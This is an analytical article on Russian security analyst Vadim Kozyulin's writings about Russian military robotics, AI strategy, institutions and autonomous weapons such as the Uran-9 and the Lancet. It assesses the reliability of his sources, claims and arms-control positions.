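# Vadim Kozyulin's analysis of Russian military robotics and AI programs

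## Who Kozyulin is, what he has written and what he argues for

Vadim Borisovich Kozyulin (born 1965) is a Russian security analyst who studies military robots, drones and artificial intelligence (AI). For at least ten years he has collected what Russian ministries, generals and arms makers disclose about these technologies, and has argued about how arms control and the law of war should treat them. His fullest survey in English is "Militarization of AI", a 2019 discussion paper for a workshop at United Nations headquarters. His most recent long work on the subject is a slide lecture from April 2026.

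### Career and post

Kozyulin graduated in 1990 from MGIMO, the Foreign Ministry's university in Moscow, and worked at the ministry and at the newspaper *Moscow News*. In 1994 he joined the PIR Center, a nongovernmental institute for international security and nuclear nonproliferation. In *ПИР-Центр. Избранное* (2024), an anthology of the center's work over thirty years, its founder, Vladimir Orlov, names Kozyulin among the five colleagues with whom he started it. According to the center's profile *Kozyulin, Vadim B*, he stayed on the staff until 2021, has been a consultant since, and has more than 300 publications. A second PIR Center profile, *Vadim Kozyulin*, lists his seats on the Russian parliament's council on humanitarian law, an international panel on regulating autonomous weapons, and a UN research institute's roundtable on AI and security.

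His main post is now as a chief researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of the Russian Foreign Ministry. By March 2022 he headed one of its research centres. Orlov apparently ran the same centre two years earlier, judging by the contributors' list in Ivanov and Gavrilova's *Новая эпоха международной безопасности* (2020) ("A New Era of International Security"), an Academy collection. The Academy also has ties to the ministry's press department, whose director, Maria Zakharova, heads an Academy department and wrote the foreword to Basov, Borisov and colleagues' *Меняющийся ландшафт международной безопасности* (2024) ("The Changing Landscape of International Security"). Neither collection has a chapter by Kozyulin. Andrei Malov of MGIMO wrote the 2024 chapter on autonomous weapons.

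Kozyulin works for the ministry that represents Russia in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, so when the two agree on policy, neither gives the other much independent support. His inventories of programs and weapons depend less on his independence, because readers can trace them to their sources. He has also written a fair number of passages that embarrass Russian officials, mostly before 2021, and these probably deserve more trust than passages that suit officials. As late as March 2022, he was explaining to a seminar why Russia lagged in drones (PIR Center, 2022).

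### The main texts

The first of Kozyulin's main texts on robots is "The New Bond: A Machine with a Licence to Kill" (2016). He wrote it with Albert Efimov, head of the robotics centre at the Skolkovo technology foundation, for the PIR Center's journal *Security Index*, and the anthology reprints it. Its readers were Russian security specialists, and its tone is often mocking.

In autumn 2018 Kozyulin set out three groups of threats from autonomous weapons on the website of the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow foreign-policy think tank. The byline gives his later Academy post, but he refers to a Geneva meeting of 23 November 2018 as upcoming, so he wrote the text before then.

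The 2019 paper followed in *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the Stanley Center and the Stimson Center. The organizers commissioned three national perspectives to inform a two-day discussion among officials, companies and researchers. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security wrote the American paper, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association supplied the Chinese one. Scharre starts from AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, while the Chinese association starts from the difference between weak and strong AI. Jennifer Spindel notes in her introduction that Kozyulin never defines AI. He starts from Russian programs, institutions and machines, which makes his paper useful as a survey. The paper is dated July 2019, but some of its notes refer to pages from that September and October,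 so he or his editors kept revising it.

Two shorter records come from PIR Center seminars. The first is the Center's statement of 31 March 2022 about a talk Kozyulin gave a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. The second is from a lecture on 2 April 2026, which the Center held jointly with MGIMO for an audience that included students. The lecture is recorded in Kozyulin's slides, *Военный искусственный интеллект* ("Military Artificial Intelligence"), and in an English summary published by PIR Center (2026).

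### Sources and method

All 46 endnotes in the 2019 paper cite public material. Ten cite Russian state bodies directly: the Kremlin, the Defence Ministry and a state research foundation. Five cite the state news agency TASS. The rest of the Russian material comes from newspapers, trade journals such as *Arsenal of the Fatherland* and, in one case, the media site of the arms maker Kalashnikov. For American systems, Kozyulin relies on outlets such as *Defense One* and *The Drive*. Nothing suggests he had access to classified data, and he writes that the Defence Ministry's main robotics testing centre "rarely reports its achievements".

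Sources like these are good for definitions, dates, budgets and stated intentions, but they are poor evidence of how well a weapon works. Kozyulin's statement that a Kalashnikov gun module can find targets and make decisions without its operator rests on a TASS report about the maker's own product, not on trial results. He can also be selective. He cites a newspaper article for the target figure in the ministry's 2015 robotization program, but leaves out the criticism in the same article, whose headline is about the ministry's unsuccessful spending on combat robots.

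He also reuses his own text in ways that can mislead, so each item in his surveys needs to be dated by its own source. In 2016 he and Efimov joked that engineers would promise a robot any function to win a state order, and listed functions from reconnaissance to mobile loudspeaker propaganda. In 2019 he repeated the list almost item for item, but without the sarcasm, as capabilities that Russian manufacturers were extending in "autonomous combat robots". He also dropped the 2016 observation that the Russian robots then in trials worked by remote control and hardly deserved to be called autonomous. In the 2026 slides, a page on the Pentagon's Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse drone video, still describes plans for 2018 as upcoming.

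### Remote control, automation, autonomy

The word "robot" causes much of the confusion in this field. The Defence Ministry's dictionary defines a combat robot as a machine with sensors, a control system and actuators that does part or all of a person's job in combat. This definition covers both radio-controlled vehicles and machines that select their own targets. The ministry sorts combat robots into three generations. The first follows a program or remote commands in an organized environment, the second adapts to unfamiliar surroundings, and the third has AI-based control. Kozyulin reported in both 2016 and 2019 that the third generation existed only as laboratory models.

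Three terms separate the cases better.

- **Remote control** means that a person steers the machine and fires its weapons over a communications link. The Russian platforms in trials in 2016 usually needed at least two operators, one to drive and one to handle the gun.
- **Automation** means a fixed response to a defined trigger. A tank's active protection system detects an incoming antitank missile and shoots at it without waiting for the crew.
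- **Autonomy** means that the machine carries out a function, such as choosing a target, without a person directing that step. A loitering munition, an armed drone that circles an area and destroys itself in hitting something, is autonomous in this sense if it selects the target itself. If an operator picks the target from the video feed, that step is under remote control.

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. States have agreed no legal definition, and Kozyulin and Efimov explained one reason in 2016: the working definition also covers torpedoes, air defence systems and cruise missiles that armies have owned for decades. Kozyulin made the same point in 2026, illustrating it with pictures of the S-400 air defence system and the Kalibr missile. The alternative is to sort weapons by how much control a person keeps,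 and the 2016 article uses a scale from Human Rights Watch to do this: a human "in the loop" must order each strike, a human "on the loop" watches and can cancel, and a human "out of the loop" does neither.

### From transparency to the case against a ban

In the 2018 article, Kozyulin sorts the threats into three groups: loss of human control over the use of force, damage to strategic stability between nuclear powers, and less time for leaders to decide. He keeps the same three headings in the 2026 lecture. The article also contains the core of his later legal view. He wrote that existing rules already list the restrictions on warfare exhaustively, so it would be a mistake to think that autonomous weapons had exposed gaps in international law that states must fill at once. He also reported the opposing worry that governments left to interpret their own duties will do so in their own favour.

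Kozyulin's emphasis is different in the 2019 paper, where he writes that military AI "obviously cannot be stopped", but "international regulation is clearly needed". He faults the Russian defence industry for treating the race to catch up as a purely technical task, with no attention to morality, and says that national security gives the military a reason to postpone moral questions. He adds that Russian civil society takes little notice of the problem.

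Kozyulin's remedy was more openness, modelled on the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency under which states exchange data on their main weapons and on plans to deploy them. He proposed that states do the same for new unmanned systems on land, at sea, under water and in the air, share data on demonstrations of remote-controlled and autonomous weapons, and give notice of certain military activities. The scheme is modest, and states could start it without agreeing what LAWS are. Its weakness is that it counts hardware, while autonomy lies largely in software. Scharre notes in the same collection that other states cannot observe software as they can observe ships or missiles.

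By March 2022 Kozyulin had three different theses, according to a PIR Center summary: that prohibiting or restricting the development of LAWS does not seem feasible, that the weapons can comply with humanitarian law "no worse than humans do, and perhaps even better", and that the real reason to consider limits is human dignity. In 2026 he went further on the first, saying that a ban is impossible. His slides list four obstacles: lack of trust, the impossibility of verification, limited radio links and electronic warfare. The first two would make a ban hard to enforce. The last two create demand for autonomous weapons because, according to the 2016 article, an enemy can jam any link, so a distant robot needs some ability to act alone.

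These obstacles are serious, but "impossible" is too strong. Scharre's paper cites the treaties on land mines and cluster munitions, which forbid production, stockpiling and use without forbidding access to the underlying technology. A ban on some uses of autonomy could be worth having even if it failed in practice, and Kozyulin does not discuss that possibility.

His evidence for the second thesis is weaker. In 2022 he said that all recorded violations of humanitarian law in recent decades had involved twentieth-century weapons. The slides illustrate this with the war in Nagorno-Karabakh. One page shows the artillery, rockets, cluster munitions and Scud missiles that investigators found had struck civilian objects, and another shows the modern drones that also flew there, which he calls prototypes of LAWS. But several of those drones, including the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, had human operators,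 so their record shows little about what a machine would do on its own. The 2016 article itself cited the many civilians killed by American drone strikes in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

In the slides, he also breaks each legal principle into technical tasks. To distinguish civilians from combatants, a machine needs a library of images and pattern recognition. To judge proportionality, it must estimate the military advantage of a strike and calculate the force required. He names no system that meets these requirements. In 2016 he and Efimov had reported that recognition software could not tell a civilian from a combatant. Software has improved enormously since, but he offers no test of whether it can now do so. Later in the same lecture he warns that military AI still hallucinates and explains its conclusions poorly. According to PIR Center, Yulia Tseshkovskaya, a commentator at the seminar,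 similarly cautioned that AI may mistake a civilian object for a military one and that human values are extremely hard to put into a form that a machine can follow.

By 2026, Kozyulin's third thesis, on human dignity, was no longer central to his argument. One of his seven conclusions on autonomous weapons that year is that ethics, human rights and human dignity are "taken into account, but not discussed". It is unclear from the slide whether he is describing the diplomatic talks or recommending a position. The conclusions also omit the data exchange of 2019. He now asks for human responsibility at every stage of a weapon's life, control that may be indirect and whose form each state chooses, and an operator's power to abort a mission in an emergency.

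### The official position and the main objection to it

That is close to Moscow's line. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), sums up the official position in two claims, that people must answer for the use of lethal force and that each state decides how. Russia holds that existing humanitarian law suffices, opposes any new treaty and rejects "meaningful human control" as an international standard. The only forum it accepts is the expert group under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In its view, commanders can meet their duty without approving each strike, through limits on targets, area and time, testing and training, and the ability to switch a weapon off.

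Russia also argues that autonomous weapons can improve compliance with the law because machines avoid errors caused by an operator's mental and physical state. In his slides, Kozyulin quotes a Russian paper from the Geneva talks of March 2019 that makes this argument. It was therefore already official policy when he wrote his survey of July 2019, but he left it out. By 2022 he was making the argument himself. He had changed employers in between, though none of the texts shows that this was why he adopted it. The ministry, in a statement he reproduces, sees no grounds for negotiating a binding instrument, but he still lists it as an open task to determine whether current law is enough and whether binding rules are needed.

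The main objection comes from the war in Ukraine. Some Russian drones trail a fibre-optic cable that no one can jam, so the operator keeps real-time control and can abort at any moment. Russia praises this safeguard in Geneva, but according to Mako, Russian forces have used such drones to hunt civilians deliberately. Mako also cites 577 civilians killed and 3,288 injured by short-range drones in 2025, with casualties up 120 percent from 2024.

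This is strong evidence against the claim that modern weapons make violations rarer. It is weaker evidence about full autonomy, since people chose those targets. Kozyulin could even cite it to support his 2026 remark that AI is merely a tool and that only humans are responsible for killing. But that remark settles only who is to blame. If each state chooses its own forms of control, as he and the ministry want, outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether the control is real.

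## His reading of Russia's official plans and institutions

### From robotics to artificial intelligence

At the start of the 2019 paper, Kozyulin writes that until 2017 Russians discussed what is now called military AI as robotics. That year the Ministry of Economic Development held a round table on AI at ARMY-2017, a military technology forum, and on 1 September President Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". Every Defence Ministry conference since then has addressed the subject.

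His date is right for when the idea became fashionable, but the idea itself is older. *Russia to develop further robotics amid foreign advanced military robots*, a 2016 TASS text about the ministry's robotics centre reprinted by Army Recognition, already lists AI among the technologies that would give robots qualities no crewed machine can have. The official definition of a combat robot is older still. *Russian Robotics* (Thomas, 2021), a survey of Russian military writing for the US Army, quotes a 1989 Soviet technical dictionary that defines a robot as a machine with humanlike behaviour that partly or fully performs human functions. The Defence Ministry's definition is almost identical but adds a combat mission. By 2019, four authors in the journal *Military Thought* were defining a robot as a system with AI that functions independently of people. The military press had started to narrow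 the meaning of "robot", while the ministry's dictionary kept the older definition.

Sources also differ on how to define the three generations of combat robot. In the version Kozyulin gives, the second generation differs from the first in its ability to cope with unfamiliar surroundings. A 2016 round table in the newspaper *Independent Military Review*, which Thomas summarizes, defined the generations by human involvement, as controlled, semi-autonomous and autonomous. A vehicle that finds its own way across rough ground but fires only on command fits the second generation in Kozyulin's version, while its place in the round table's version depends on whether one looks at navigation or firing.

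Kozyulin's remark that the third generation existed only as laboratory models was fair for its time. Russian specialists wrote in 2019 that only a human, working by remote control, could decide to open fire. CSIS, a Washington think tank, concludes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat, based partly on Ukrainian analysis of captured drones. If CSIS is right, Kozyulin's remark no longer holds.

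### The plans from 2000 to 2019

In 2000 the Defence Ministry adopted a program called Robotization of Weapons and Military Equipment—2015. Researchers built and tested experimental models of ground robots. Engineers never began the next stage, turning tested models into robots the army could order, and research on ground robots also stopped. Kozyulin takes this history from Igor Kalyaev and Ivan Rubtsov's article "Combat Robots Need a Program" (title translated), published in 2012, when the program nominally had three years left.

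Its successor was Creation of Advanced Military Robotics for 2025. Kozyulin says the ministry started it in September 2015, but that date is probably about a year too late. Deputy Defence Minister Pavel Popov said in December 2014 that the ministry had approved the program that year, according to Al Defaiya's *Russia Approves Program to Develop Military Robots* (2014), and the TASS text dates the minister's approval to October 2014. Samuel Bendett, an American specialist on Russian military technology, also gave 2014 in a discussion published by CNAS (2020), and added that the document is classified. Because of this secrecy, outsiders know the program mostly through officials' remarks about it.

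Russian specialists were already criticizing the planning in public. Khripunov, Chirov and Blagodaryashchev (2015), in *Военная робототехника* ("Military Robotics"), list the program alongside a concept for using military robots up to 2030, which is apparently what Kozyulin means by the General Staff's plan. They grant that such documents stimulated research, but call them mostly conceptual and fragmentary, with no quantified case for which tasks need robots. Requirements rested largely on expert opinion influenced by the interests of individual departments, and nobody had systematic data from trials or field use. As a result, engineers built many machines that were technically respectable but had unrelated designs. Kozyulin used none of this criticism, though his readers would have learned more from it than from the program's title.

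The program's results are hard to measure. TASS reported that between 2011 and 2016 the forces' stock of drones grew ninefold, ground robots threefold and naval robots fourfold, but gave no starting numbers. *Роботизация поля боя* ("Robotization of the Battlefield"), a set of slides from the Centre for Strategic Research North-West (2026), describes the regular structures as unready in 2022, eight years after the minister approved the program.

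The next two items on Kozyulin's list have less substance. On 16 December 2015 Putin issued a decree creating a National Center for the Development of Technologies and Basic Elements of Robotics and told the Advanced Research Foundation to support it. Kozyulin reports nothing that the center produced and leaves it out of his own list of institutions. The Strategy of Scientific and Technological Development of December 2016 set priorities for the whole economy, including robotic systems, machine learning and AI alongside new materials and manufacturing methods, with no military program attached.

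The national AI strategy followed in October 2019. The decree required the government to draw up a federal AI project, and Kozyulin writes that up to 90 billion rubles ($1.4 billion) "will be spent" on it in six years. His source for the sum is a Kremlin meeting of 30 May 2019, more than four months before the decree. The figure is therefore a ceiling that officials announced in advance, not a record of what the government later spent. Spread evenly, the 90 billion comes to 15 billion rubles a year. According to CSIS, the strategy's later revision starts from corporate AI investment of 123 billion rubles a year, though neither sum is a military budget.

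His list omits the State Armament Program, which may matter more than any document he includes. This ten-year plan defines which weapons the forces will develop or modernize, and a robotization target would have to go through it to become orders. The program is classified, but Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Rogozin had said by December 2014 that robotics would be among the top priorities for 2016–2025. In June 2025 Putin ordered that the next program be built around AI and other advanced technologies, including ground and naval robots.

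### Thirty percent of what?

Kozyulin writes that the General Staff's plan calls for about 30 percent of Russian military equipment to be remotely controlled by 2025. He cites a 2018 article with a critical headline in the newspaper *Nasha Versiya*. The article is a poor source for an official target, but better ones exist.

Sputnik's *Metal Warriors* (March 2017), drawing on the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, attributed the 30 percent figure to the military's concept for developing and using robots. Under that concept, robots should make up that share of the "overall structure of Russian military equipment" within eight years. Thomas notes that an S. Popov gave the same share and date in the Defence Ministry's *Army Journal* in August 2017. Sergey Popov was then head of the ministry's robotics centre, which TASS credits with drafting both the concept and the 2025 program. The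 figure was therefore genuine and can be traced to the robotics centre.

It is much less clear what the 30 percent figure measured. Sputnik's version refers to the structure of military equipment and Popov's to the army's weaponry and hardware. An earlier blog post, *Russia Aims to Have 30% of its Combat Power to be Robotic* (The Dragon's Tales, 2016), refers to "combat power" and attributes the figure to the Military-Industrial Commission, though a blog is weak evidence for either detail. Taken literally, Kozyulin's own wording, "remotely controlled", would exclude autonomous machines.

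Whether a brigade meets the 30 percent target depends on what is counted. If every item counts equally, a brigade with 100 armoured vehicles can reach 30 percent by buying 43 small drones, without automating any vehicles. If only vehicles count, it must replace 30 of them. Measuring by combat power would require a way to weigh a quadcopter against a tank, and no published version of the target includes one. Khripunov and his colleagues had complained about this lack of quantitative grounding in 2015.

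The 30 percent figure may have come from abroad. According to a separate text on Army Recognition, the US ground forces planned for 30 percent robotic systems by 2025. Vasily Burenok, a Russian weapons scientist, mentions an American plan to replace more than 30 percent of combat vehicles in army brigades by 2030 (Burenok (2025), in *Battlefield Robotization*). The similarity doesn't prove that Russian planners copied the figure.

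Now that 2025 has passed, the available official figures measure other things. In September 2025, Defence Minister Andrei Belousov said that up to 80 percent of fire missions in the war zone involve unmanned systems (China Daily, 2025). This figure measures use, so one flight by a cheap drone counts as much as an artillery strike. The same month, a Ukrainian intelligence official said that Russia aimed to raise unmanned systems to 40 percent of all systems on the battlefield at some future date (Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's intelligence reveals Russia's plans for missile and fighter jet output*, 2025). The official gave no current share and represents Russia's opponent in the war.

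Russia very probably passed 30 percent if all items are counted, including drones, but almost certainly did not for armoured vehicles. Belousov said in April 2025 that the forces had received "several hundred" ground robots in 2024 and would get about ten times as many in 2025, according to Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia's growing combat ground robot fleet*. The most widely used model, the Kuryer, is a small tracked carrier for loads of up to 200 kilograms. The machines shown in 2017 as contributions to the concept included the Vikhr, a 14.7-ton robot on the chassis of an infantry fighting vehicle. In 2025 Burenok still describes uncrewed armour as something Russia is developing by converting existing tanks and carriers. His article is about battlefield robots but doesn't mention the Russian target.

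### The five institutions

By 2019, Kozyulin writes, Russia had "finished shaping" a network of organizations for military robotics. He describes five.

The Defence Ministry's commission for robotic systems, chaired by Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu, was the network's top political body. Its job was to settle common design procedures, reduce the number of robot types and coordinate departments. The Main Department for Research and Technological Support of Advanced Technologies, or GUNID, acted as the customer and set the terms of contracts for military robots. The Main Research and Testing Robotics Centre, which the government founded in February 2014, did the ministry's applied research and trials. Kozyulin calls it one of the country's most secretive military organizations, which is a little overstated, since the TASS text describes its duties at length: state standards and manuals, the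 equipping of test ranges, specialist training, and a scientific board that vetted manufacturers' proposals.

The other two institutions, the Advanced Research Foundation and the ERA technopolis, dealt with more distant technology. In an interview with Mind Matters (2020), Bendett compared the foundation to DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. The foundation builds proofs of concept whether or not the army ever fields them. In 2018 it proposed that the ministry concentrate its AI work on speech recognition, image recognition, control of autonomous systems and support for weapons over their life cycle. ERA, a military research campus on the Black Sea coast, was meant to bring together scientifically trained soldiers and industry. Kozyulin expected it to have about 600 personnel by 2020, and reported that more than 80 research and industrial enterprises planned to open laboratories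 or engineering units there.

On paper, this is a sensible chain from research through testing to purchase. But the commission was to develop common procedures, GUNID a "unified ideology", and the robotics centre common standards, so three bodies shared the job of standardizing everyone else's work. They don't seem to have finished it. In 2015 Khripunov and his colleagues listed unsettled terminology among the field's defects. Seven years later ERA staff were still working on how to classify military robots, in Panamareva, Antropov and Khusnutdinov (2022), *Классификация робототехнических комплексов военного назначения* ("Classification of Military Robotic Systems"). Kozyulin's word "finished" describes how the system was organized, and he offers no evidence on how well it worked.

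### How the map has changed

In describing the five bodies, Kozyulin mentions AI by name only as one of ERA's many research fields. The Defence Ministry has since created a separate AI directorate, and in 2022 it adopted a concept on developing and using weapons with AI. The official vocabulary had merged robotics and AI, but their administration is now partly separate.

The larger change came above the ministry, where a February 2024 revision of the national strategy set new targets for 2030. These include raising computing capacity from 0.073 to 1 exaflop and the number of AI graduates from about 3,000 to 15,500 a year. The strategy barely reflects Putin's 2017 remark about ruling the world. CSIS reads it as a plan to apply models that others have developed, not to lead frontier research. In November 2025 Putin called for a national AI headquarters above the ministries, saying that existing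 working groups lacked the "administrative resource" to push AI through the whole system. He also said that defence must rely only on domestic AI.

In February 2026 Putin created a presidential commission on AI. Its members include the defence minister, the head of the FSB security service, the chief executive of the state bank Sberbank and a former Yandex executive, according to Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard to newly created AI commission* (2026). CSIS concludes from this that civilian and military AI will come together under the president, which may prove right. However, the decree's stated purpose, as quoted in Business Magazine's *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development* (2026), covers the economy, the social sphere and public administration. A government subcommittee that followed in March has the same civilian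 remit, according to KKMP's *The Russian government has established a subcommittee on the development and implementation*. A draft AI law, also from March, exempts defence entirely. The new bodies may therefore determine the supply of computing power, models and specialists, while the military continues to choose its weapons.

The military's structure for unmanned systems has also changed. Putin ordered a separate unmanned systems branch of the armed forces in autumn 2025, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare*. Defence Blog reports that each military grouping organizes its own production of ground robots. That is hard to reconcile with GUNID being the single customer or with a commission limiting the number of types. Shoigu, whose chairmanship gave the commission its authority, left the ministry in 2024.

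Of the five bodies Kozyulin names, the Foundation and ERA probably still have some importance as sponsors of longer-term research, and the army still needs the robotics centre's work on testing and standards. The commission and GUNID have lost the most, because their power depended on new designs passing through them. These judgements are tentative. CSIS names none of the five in its account of Russia's policy architecture, but that account relies on published and largely civilian documents, in which military research bodies would rarely appear.

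Kozyulin could have seen that the planning was weak, since Russian specialists had published this and his own source put it in a headline. He could hardly have foreseen the pattern CSIS describes, in which volunteers and civilian engineers build a drone in a garage, units try it at the front, and the state pays to mass-produce only what works. The Russian slides of 2026 also show that technology, which used to pass from the defence industry to civilian firms, now moves the other way. In 2019 Kozyulin had quoted a statement in the 2016 strategy that almost nothing passed between the two sectors in either direction.

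He recorded that Sergey Popov, the head of the ministry's robotics centre, told TASS in 2017 that the trend in robotics was "smart, small, many, and inexpensive". That description fits the war well, but the ministry still went into it without enough small drones.

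## His account of the weapons and command systems

Kozyulin writes less about individual weapons than about plans and institutions. He describes most weapons in a sentence or two, often in the manufacturer's terms. That is a problem for his argument about LAWS, which depends on how much a machine does without a person, because manufacturers have good reason to exaggerate their machines' autonomy.

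### Uran-9

The Uran-9 is a remote-controlled combat vehicle the size of a small tank, armed with a 30 mm cannon, a machine gun and antitank missiles. Kozyulin gives it one line in his 2026 slides, in a list of "precursors" of LAWS that also includes Israel's Harop loitering munition, a South Korean machine-gun turret and an American antiship missile. He gives no fuller comment on it in his 2018 article or 2019 paper.

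Its record was public by then. In April 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Defence Ministry institute, told a conference in St Petersburg how the vehicle had performed in a trial in Syria. Bendett (2018), in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*, and Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* give the main findings:

- **Control range:** 300–500 metres among low-rise buildings, against a planned 3 kilometres.
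- **Lost links:** 17 losses of control lasting up to a minute, and two lasting up to an hour and a half.
- **Cannon:** six firing delays and one complete failure. The vehicle could fire only when stationary, because nothing stabilized its weapons and sights.
- **Sensors:** the cameras could identify targets at no more than 2 kilometres.

An operator 300 metres away is within rifle range, so the vehicle no longer serves its purpose of keeping soldiers out of danger. Neither account gives the total running time needed to calculate a failure rate. Still, the findings are fairly credible because they came from the ministry's own institute. Anisimov expected combat robots to remain ineffective in battle for another 10 to 15 years.

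The army kept the vehicle anyway. It took part in the Zapad-2021 exercise, where it reportedly destroyed targets 3 to 5 kilometres away, but Bendett points out in *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War* that this was a scripted drill. By May 2024 Russia had not used the vehicle in Ukraine.

Kozyulin's slide lists the Uran-9, a remotely controlled vehicle, as a precursor of LAWS. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, credits it with some limited ability to find and engage an enemy without manual direction, but the reported Syrian results don't show that ability in use. Judged by what it does, the Uran-9 is no closer to LAWS than any other radio-controlled gun. Kozyulin would have a better case if he meant that its faults push engineers towards autonomy. A vehicle that can lose its link for 90 minutes needs some way to act alone, and Bendett reported in 2018 that its designers were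 working on one. But that argument isn't on the slide, and unless Kozyulin explained the entry aloud, his audience could easily have taken the Uran-9 for a weapon that picks its own targets.

### Soratnik and the neural-network gun module

The Soratnik is a mid-sized combat vehicle from Kalashnikov, armed with a machine gun and Kornet antitank missiles. In the 2019 paper, Kozyulin describes it alongside a Kalashnikov gun module based on neural networks (programs that learn to recognize patterns from examples). He writes that the module can "gain targets and make decisions" without its operator, and that the Soratnik applies "lessons learned" to new missions. His source for both is the TASS report on Kalashnikov's claims.

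These are three separate claims. Recognizing a vehicle in a camera image was plausible in 2017. It is unclear from the phrase "make decisions" whether the module also decides to fire. Learning from experience is harder than it sounds, because a network doesn't normally improve through use alone. Someone has to collect and check new images, retrain the network and load it back onto the machine. CSIS describes a Russian product for drones, Mushtra-E, that automates this cycle, but Kozyulin names nothing comparable for the Soratnik.

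In the 2026 slides he repeats the claim about the module almost unchanged, but now calls the Soratnik a system for the "semi-autonomous" destruction of targets, which is more cautious and probably closer to the truth. According to Bendett, every ground robot Russia developed before 2022 had an operator fairly close by and was built in very small numbers. The military tested the Soratnik in Syria in what it called "near-combat conditions" but had not sent it to Ukraine by May 2024, so there is almost no combat record to check the maker's claims against.

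### KUB and Lancet

Kalashnikov presented the KUB-BLA loitering munition in February 2019 and the ZALA Lancet that June. Kozyulin puts the gap at six months, although his endnote dates the Lancet announcement to 24 June. He wrongly attributes the nickname "kamikaze drone" to an ability to "independently detect and attack targets". The name refers to the drone destroying itself, and it applies even when a person steers the drone all the way to its target.

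Kozyulin also reports the manufacturer's narrower claim that the Lancet can independently acquire "an assigned target" and attack it. By that description, someone assigns the target and the drone then homes in on it by itself. Kozyulin's sentence implies that the drone also chooses what to hit, and only then would it count as a LAWS.

The war in Ukraine fits the narrower description. According to CSIS, a reconnaissance drone usually films a possible target and sends the video to a ground station, where the crew select the target and send its coordinates and image to the Lancet. In the final approach, the operator can switch on software that refines the aim, including against moving vehicles. One Lancet operator called the program "Ira", and CSIS traces the name to IRRA, which the Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, sells for civilian work such as inspecting energy sites. Newer Lancets reportedly aim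 for weak points on particular types of vehicle.

Even the final approach may involve less AI than the publicity suggests. ZALA said a Lancet had hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone, but Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path in the footage looked human-controlled. All this evidence concerns the Lancet. Kozyulin cites nothing specific on how the KUB finds its targets, so only the general description supports his claim about it. By 2026 he had dropped the word "independently" and defined a loitering munition as a guided weapon that can search for targets and hit them.

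### S-70 Okhotnik

The Okhotnik is a heavy jet drone that the aircraft maker Sukhoi designed to fly with crewed fighters. It first flew in August 2019, which may be why it is missing from a paper dated July. Kozyulin's 2026 slide only names it in a list of projects similar to the "loyal wingman", a drone that carries weapons for a piloted fighter or is sacrificed to protect it. The slide gives a price of $2–3 million and a payload of two small-diameter bombs. Those bombs are American, so the figures evidently describe the first aircraft on the list, the American XQ-58A Valkyrie, not the Okhotnik.

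The Okhotnik has little known combat history. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot one down over eastern Ukraine, apparently after its operators lost control of it.

Kozyulin classifies the aircraft under swarm tactics, where there is also little evidence of Russian progress. In 2021 the drone maker Kronshtadt presented the Grom, a combat drone that was supposed to direct up to ten smaller drones and reassign their tasks in flight, but it was still in development in 2024. CSIS found no evidence that Russia had fielded such swarms. It reasons that Russia would have used them if it could, since its army has been so willing to try half-finished systems in combat.

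### The twofold gain in air defence

One sentence in Kozyulin's 2019 paper shows how an error can enter a survey like this. He writes that the Russian military "has already learned" to make combat systems more effective with AI. As an example, he cites two military institutes' finding that air and missile defence became twice as efficient when it worked closely with "early warning systems".

The article he cites is instead about electronic warfare (EW). According to its title, the Defence Ministry will combine air defence divisions with EW battalions. One of the two institutes he names in his sentence is the Research Institute of Electronic Warfare. Kozyulin's 2018 article attributes the same twofold gain to working "in conjunction with EW systems", and his 2026 slide credits electronic warfare, spelled out in Russian. Most likely he, a translator or an editor expanded the abbreviation wrongly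 in 2019.

The mistake changes the account of how the protection works. Early warning detects an attack sooner, which gives the defenders more time. Electronic warfare interferes with the attacker's radar, navigation or radio links, so fewer weapons arrive on course.

It also removes the apparent connection with AI. Jammers and missile batteries can help each other without machine learning if an officer puts them under one command. Kozyulin placed the result in a paragraph about regrouping forces to exploit AI in 2018, and under the heading of outsourcing command and intelligence to AI in 2026. He identifies no algorithm that produced the gain in any of the three texts. Some Russian electronic warfare reportedly uses AI. Interfax's *Russian Armed Forces to be supplied with AI-based electronic warfare systems*, relaying the newspaper *Izvestia*, describes a system called Bylina that chooses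 the best way to suppress enemy equipment, but nothing links Bylina to the twofold figure.

"Twofold" is itself unclear. If a battery stops 40 of 100 incoming missiles, doubling its efficiency could mean stopping 80, or halving the number that get through and so stopping 70. Kozyulin doesn't say which measure the institutes used, or whether they ran trials or a simulation. The claim probably shouldn't be listed among Russian achievements in AI.

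### The National Defense Operations Center

The Center opened in Moscow in 2014 to gather information on the military and political situation and to give the armed forces a single point of control. According to the 2019 paper, its software monitors open sources, models how major world events might develop and automatically prepares recommendations. In the 2026 slides, Kozyulin calls the Center the "giant nervous system" of the Russian forces and says it connects 73 federal bodies with 1,320 state corporations and defence enterprises, translates from six languages and recognizes people and objects in images.

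According to the same slide, the Russian Center can store 236 petabytes of data, compared with 12 for its Pentagon counterpart, and has a computing speed of 16 petaflops, compared with 5. (A petabyte is a million gigabytes, and a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.)

Kozyulin gives neither a source nor a date for the figures, and they are probably old. According to the slide, the Center can direct combat in Syria, which suggests a date in the years after Russia intervened there in 2015. The figures don't appear in the 2019 paper, but in it he cites a June 2016 article comparing Russian and American command systems, which may be their source.

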